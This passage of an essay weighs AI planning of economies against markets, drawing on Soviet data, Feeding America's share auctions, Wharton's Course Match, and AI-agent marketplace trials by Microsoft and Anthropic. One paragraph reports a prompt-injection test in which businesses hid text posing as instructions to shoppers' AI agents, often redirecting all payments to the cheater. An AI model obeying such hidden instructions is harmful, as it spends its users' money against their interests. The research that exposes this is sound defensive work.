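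Dai thought that a country might put its whole economy under one AI and outgrow the others, forcing them to copy it or lose influence. Shah doubted this, because a country with a less efficient economy does not disappear, and its voters may be content. Dai replied that such a country would still lose bargaining power, and they agreed that military competition would add to the pressure. But Dai also acknowledged, as a reason for caution, that many Western intellectuals had once expected on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets.

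Shah also pointed out that loyal workers can still find it hard to coordinate. In his experience of large companies, coordination was hard because the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, not because he disagreed with it. Dai suggested running each division almost like a separate company, with its own profits and losses. Shah replied that if a division was the only supplier of something, the company would have to rely on it even if it was inefficient. He guessed that this effect was small, and came to agree that conflicts of interest were the bigger problem.

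In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that central planners can manage standardised production but struggle when technology is changing, because they lack local knowledge and try too few approaches. He contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's state-controlled electronics centre, with Silicon Valley, where many firms experimented independently. Soviet officials also had conflicting interests and political careers to protect, so the comparison is not a clean test of what copies of an AI could do. But copies with the same values may also agree on which ideas are worth trying.

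Copies of an AI could specialise, with one learning to run bakeries and another to run mines. That would help them use local knowledge but make it harder for any one copy to understand the whole company's plan. AI could therefore make firms much larger without making a single firm the most efficient arrangement. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, AI can also lead to larger firms by making local knowledge easier to transfer.

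Parts of the AI market are already concentrated. Frey reported in 2025 that Nvidia supplied about 92 per cent of the specialised chips used to train large language models. Acemoglu thinks governments may now have to regulate companies to preserve the decentralisation that Hayek valued. Frey credits American antitrust policy, including the break-up of the telephone company AT&T, with helping new firms create the internet economy. But he warns that established companies lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Regulators would also have to consider more than prices, since the merger of the flour company and the bakery makes bread cheaper.

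## Trials of plans, markets and mixtures of the two

Planned economies did worse than market economies. That record is hard to apply to an AI planner because an economy can fall behind for several reasons. Its factories may waste materials, its workers and machines may be in the wrong industries, or it may be slow to find new products and methods. A planner with a better computer could allocate resources better and still be slow to find new products and methods.

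### Where the planned economies fell behind

Murrell (1991), in *Can Neoclassical Economics Underpin the Reform of Centrally Planned Economies?*, reviewed studies that measured these faults separately. He had no doubt that market economies had done better, but he asked whether the textbook account, in which prices lead every firm to use resources efficiently, explains why.

A factory's *technical efficiency* is its output as a percentage of what the best factory could produce with the same inputs and technology. Soviet cotton refineries averaged 92.9 per cent. In similar studies, a sample of American power stations scored 90.4 per cent and ten French industries scored between 71 and 94 per cent. One researcher used the same method to compare farming across countries and got 93 per cent for the Soviet republics and 92 per cent for Finland and comparable American states and Canadian provinces.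 The Soviet figures are surprising, given how often Soviet managers hoarded materials and hid how much they could produce.

Most of these figures compare a factory with the best ones in its own country, so a country where every factory was equally wasteful would score 100 per cent. Murrell thinks this is unlikely to explain the results, because late deliveries and meddling officials would have hurt some factories more than others. A study of Polish state and private farms avoided the problem by judging both against one standard, and found little difference between them. Both kinds of farm operated in the same planned economy, so any inefficiency may have come more from that economy than from who owned the farms.

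Planners also seem to have sent machines and workers to roughly sensible industries. The economist Robert Whitesell estimated that the Soviet Union would have gained only 2 per cent of national output by allocating them as efficiently as the United States did. But another study found that the Soviet loss from misplaced resources had risen to 10 per cent by 1975. Hungary could have gained 20 per cent by matching West Germany, but its allocation became less efficient after reforms in 1968 moved decisions away from the centre.

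These studies of allocation do not measure whether people wanted the goods. A country that efficiently made millions of boots in the wrong sizes would score well. Murrell recalls how little variety travellers found in Eastern Europe, but mentions the omission only in a footnote. This omission is the largest gap in this evidence for judging how well a system serves people's preferences.

Planning did worse in broader comparisons. Abram Bergson estimated in 1987 that workers in four socialist countries produced roughly a quarter to a third less than Western workers with similar amounts of capital and land. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found in 1995 that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education.

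Slow innovation probably explains much of this. Murrell agrees that the planned economies innovated poorly, but he doubts that the main problem was a reluctance to adopt better production methods. In industries where those methods were changing quickly, the planned economies exported about as much as they imported, while Western countries at a similar level of development had a marked disadvantage. The weakness was more likely in developing new products and starting new firms, which fits Hayek's argument about undiscovered knowledge better than Mises's argument about calculation. The data are poor, but if this reading is right, calculation was the smaller of the Soviet planners' problems, and a faster computer would have solved only that one.

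### Pretend money for food banks

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year among 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it assigned the food centrally. It then switched to auctions, which Prendergast helped to design and describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue. Their position depended on how much food they had received compared with their *Goal Factor*, which is roughly the number of poor people in their area. When a truckload became available, the charity offered it to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to answer. A load that the food bank refused still counted as food received.

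The queue did what its designers intended. A food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food. But the charity treated every pound of food alike, and it supplied only about a quarter of what food banks received. It knew little about the food they got elsewhere, so it would offer potatoes to the food bank in Idaho when it already had a warehouse full of them.

The new system, called the Choice System, works in four steps:

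1. Each food bank receives a budget of *shares*, a currency that buys nothing outside the system, in proportion to its Goal Factor.
2. Twice each weekday, food banks send in secret bids for truckloads. The highest bidder for each load wins it and pays its bid.
3. At midnight the system hands the day's spent shares back to all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spent 10,000 and one food bank has 2 per cent of the need, it gets 200.
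4. As the supply of food grows, the charity issues more shares, so that prices stay steady and past prices are a useful guide to bidding.

To protect small food banks, the designers let them borrow shares or bid jointly for a load. Food banks can also bid less than zero for unwanted food, earning up to 2,000 shares for taking it away. This keeps donors happy, since they want their warehouses cleared.

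The charity learned from the auctions that a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Produce was cheap because many food banks already had more than they could use, not because they disliked it. Food banks with few other donors mostly bought the cheap foods, while better-supplied ones bought cereal and pasta and left some of their shares unspent. As a result, the poorly supplied food banks received 66 per cent more of the cheap foods than under the old system, and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones.

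John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan and sat on the design committee, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He said he didn't believe in markets, but he became one of the system's keenest users. The designers created a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, and by the time Prendergast wrote about the system, no food bank had submitted one. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

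*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates the gain from the auctions at 21 per cent of the food's value, or $115 million a year. Prendergast had helped to build the system he was assessing, but Altmann, an economist who had no part in designing it, found a larger gain. His *Choice by Design* uses later bidding records to simulate both systems and concludes that the auctions were worth as much as 32.7 per cent more food. It estimates that about 88 per cent of food banks were better off. Both economists infer what food is worth from the food banks' bids, so their estimates depend on the food banks knowing what their clients need.

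Altmann then changed the old system into the new one a step at a time.

| Change | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| Offer each load to every food bank instead of about ten | 16% |
| Auction each load to the highest bidder | 36% |
| Auction the day's loads at the same time instead of one by one | 48% |

Nearly half of the gain came from letting food banks see everything on offer before they chose. Under the queue, they were about three times as willing to accept a load, because they did not know when they would next be offered food or what it would be. A planner could also wait and allocate a whole day's food together. But Altmann could not simulate this without bids, so it's unclear how much of the 48 per cent a planner would achieve.

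The old queue was also a weak basis for comparison. Prendergast found that the charity could have designed a somewhat better central system with the information it had, but not one that came close to the auctions. Altmann estimates that changes in food banks' stocks, which neither he nor the charity could see, account for about 93 per cent of the variation in bidding that he could not otherwise explain. An AI planner might be able to observe those stocks, which would give it much of the information that the bids reveal.

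Budgets based on need avoid the usual objection to markets, that people with more money count for more. Because a food bank can do little to change the number of poor people in its area, these budgets also come close to the lump-sum transfers that governments find hard to arrange. Prendergast thinks two other conditions helped. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that finds nothing it wants can save its shares and try again the next day. Food banks also expect to exist for many years, so saving makes sense to them. A patient who needs a kidney this month could not save shares and wait in the same way.

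### A computer that shops for students

Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, also has a computer choose students' courses. About 1,700 students compete for places in up to 350 courses each term, and the school doesn't want to sell the places for money. Since 2013 it has used Course Match, which Eric Budish, Gérard Cachon, Judd Kessler and Abraham Othman designed based on a theory Budish published in 2011.

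In the theory, students get nearly equal budgets of pretend money, and the task is to find prices at which each course fills up. The budgets cannot be exactly equal. Suppose Ana and Ben must each take two of four courses, and each course has one place. Both rank the courses in the order finance, negotiation, strategy and accounting, and both care most about getting finance. With equal budgets they would always want the same two courses, so no prices could divide the four places between them.

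Now give Ana 102 and Ben 100, and set these prices:

| Course | Price |
|---|---|
| Finance | 101 |
| Negotiation | 98 |
| Strategy | 2 |
| Accounting | 0 |

Ana can afford finance, but only with accounting. Ben cannot afford finance, so he buys negotiation and strategy for exactly 100. Every place is full, and Ana's slightly larger budget has not let her take both of the most popular courses. If they had instead chosen whole schedules one after the other, in random order, the first would have got finance and negotiation and the second would have got what was left.

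Course Match does this for the whole school. Students rate courses from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. The program then tries a list of prices, finds the best schedule each student could afford, and counts how many students want each course. It changes the prices and repeats the process, avoiding prices it has just tried. It solves billions of these scheduling problems in a run. Finally, it raises prices until no course is overfull and offers the remaining empty places to students who want them.

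This resembles Lange's planning board, but at Wharton the shortages occur only in the computer's calculations, and students start classes only after the search is over.

Perfect prices may not exist, because students can't take two thirds of a course. Budish proved that some prices always come close. If there are M courses and nobody takes more than k of them, and 2k is no larger than M, there are prices for which the error is at most

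√(2kM) / 2.

The error here is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between places and demand in each course. If there are 50 courses and each student takes five, the error is at most about 11 places, whether the school has 500 students or 50,000. As in other large markets, students have little to gain by lying about their preferences.

Students can still make mistakes in the ratings they enter. Before the school adopted the system, Budish and Kessler tested it on 132 Wharton students and asked them to choose between pairs of schedules. Roughly one choice in six contradicted the same student's ratings. Ermis Soumalias and colleagues later proposed using machine learning to correct this. Their program estimates a student's preferences from her ratings, then updates the estimate after she compares a few schedules chosen to reveal the most about her tastes. They tested it on simulated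 students whose mistakes were based on the earlier experiment. With ten comparisons per student, the average student did 7 to 11 per cent better and the worst-off student 17 to 29 per cent better.

Wharton's system is hard to classify as either a market or a planner. One computer collects everyone's preferences and assigns every place, as a planner would. But apart from the adjustments at the end, it gives each student something she would have bought for herself at common prices. The choice between markets and planners involves several decisions, and a society could settle each of them differently.

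| | Ordinary market | Feeding America | Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the goods at first | Many owners | Mostly the charity | The school |
| What determines budgets | Wealth and income | Need | Near equality |
| Who chooses | Buyers | Food banks | A program, using students' ratings |
| What finds the prices | Trading | Auctions | The same program |

In surveys at Wharton, students were more satisfied with the new system for assigning courses than with the auction it replaced, and they thought it was fairer. However, the school still decides how many courses to offer and who teaches them, and students cannot use their ratings to get a course that it does not offer.

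### Letting AI write the rules

In 2020 Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced the *AI Economist*, which used AI to tax and redistribute income in a simulated economy. A few workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded with each other and built houses for income. A separate program set tax rates for seven income brackets and divided the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the program both learned by trial and error, each adjusting to the other.

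The program set taxes to maximise total output multiplied by a measure of equality, which runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An output of 100 with an equality of 0.5 scores 50. A tax that cut output to 90 but raised equality to 0.6 would increase the score to 54. After training, the program's taxes scored 16 per cent better than those from a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

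When people played a version of the game, the AI's taxes lost most of their advantage on this score and did about as well as Saez's formula. The researchers had also chosen the goal themselves. In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to get the goal from the players instead.

Four people played an investment game in which one usually started with more coins than the others. Each decided how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule determined each player's share. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and contributes 6, while the other three start with 4 coins each and contribute 2 each. The fund grows from 12 coins to 19.2.

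| Sharing rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The researchers trained simulated players to behave and vote like people who had already played. They trained an AI to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. The rule it learned was mostly like the last one in the table, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule and voted between them. A majority preferred the AI's rule to each of the three in the table.

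A system that maximises votes may treat minorities badly, and Koster and colleagues said their results were not a case for government by AI. In a follow-up published in 2025, they trained an AI to share out a resource that lasts only if people give some of it back. It did better than simpler rules by being less generous when the resource ran low and by temporarily withholding it from people who gave too little. After studying what the AI did, the researchers wrote a similar rule that they could explain, and players preferred it to the AI's.

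In a later simulation, *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had one language model propose tax schedules for up to 100 workers, played by other language models using descriptions based on American census data. The proposed taxes produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula. But the AI Economist also beat that formula in simulation and only matched it when tested with people, and nobody has yet tested Karten's taxes that way.

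### AI agents in the marketplace

In the trials above, AI allocated goods or set rules from the centre. AI agents could also shop and sell for individual people, but Hadfield and Koh note that there are still few tests of how such agents perform when they deal with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest tests, which Microsoft researchers built with a colleague at Arizona State University. AI agents acted for up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

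One customer, for example, wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers valued a complete match at twice the dish's average price. If that average is $11, a complete match is worth $22, and getting one for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. A restaurant without live music is worth nothing to her, so spending $9 there leaves her $9 worse off. Her agent had to find suitable restaurants, ask about what their listings left out, and pay for one of their offers.

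When agents received the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search, the leading commercial models did worse, but they still beat a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned, and the one that contacted all of them got no better results by doing so.

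The agents also accepted offers too quickly. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and they rarely chose the third. At the low end, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from answering faster than from cooking better or charging less.

This distorts prices as well as harming customers. Independent mistakes could average out in a large market, but every model in this experiment made the same mistake, so adding more shoppers would not help.

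The researchers also let businesses cheat. Some claimed fake awards, some invented reviews, and some hid text in their descriptions that posed as instructions to the customer's AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the cheating business. Newer models may have fewer of these faults. Real customers can also leave reviews and avoid a restaurant that disappointed them, whereas the simulated market had no repeat business, so customers couldn't learn from bad experiences.

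In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic tried something similar with real people and real belongings. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees. The company's model Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and buy. Each then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, which bargained without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Most said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

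The company ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two versions, it secretly gave about half the people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both differences are more than a fifth of the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one version, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. People with Opus also completed about two more deals on average.

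The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice, and they rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in another, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so people could not easily make up for having a weaker agent.

This was a small trial by a company that sells such agents, and the participants were its own employees, who had volunteered. The results still suggest another way a market could give some people more weight than others. When Opus sells a bicycle for a higher price, the seller gains what the buyer loses, so the direct effect is to move money to whoever has the better agent. If wealthy people could buy better agents, this would add to their existing advantage. Course Match avoids this because one program chooses courses for every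 student with equal skill, though students who describe their tastes badly still lose out. A government could give everyone the same agent, but it would then have a great deal of influence over what people bought.

### What nobody has tried

Nobody has let an AI system allocate the resources of a whole economy. Feeding America and Wharton distribute things that already exist, and neither uses its pretend prices to choose between building a steelworks and a railway. Soviet planners made such decisions for decades, but without anything like modern AI, and Chile's Cybersyn ended before anyone could tell how well it could work.

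No AI in these trials had much authority either. Food banks get most of their food from other donors, Wharton's staff can replace Course Match, and Koster's players risked only small sums. Anthropic's agents could spend people's money without asking, but only $100 of it. So these trials provide almost no evidence about whether people could correct a powerful planner or stop somebody from taking control of it.

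The trials also relied on people to express what they wanted through bids, ratings, votes or interviews. An AI planner serving a whole society would have to infer far more than people could tell it. The closest thing to a test of such inference happened by accident in Anthropic's market, when an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well from a short interview, but it lacked the information that he already had that snowboard.

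Food banks would be a good place to try this deliberately. An AI system could receive live warehouse records from some food banks and predict which loads each one needed, while the others continued to bid. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the auctions' advantage comes from information that a planner could collect. The trial would have to last long enough for managers to discover that a food bank with an emptier warehouse gets more food, because some of them might then start to leave stock off their records.
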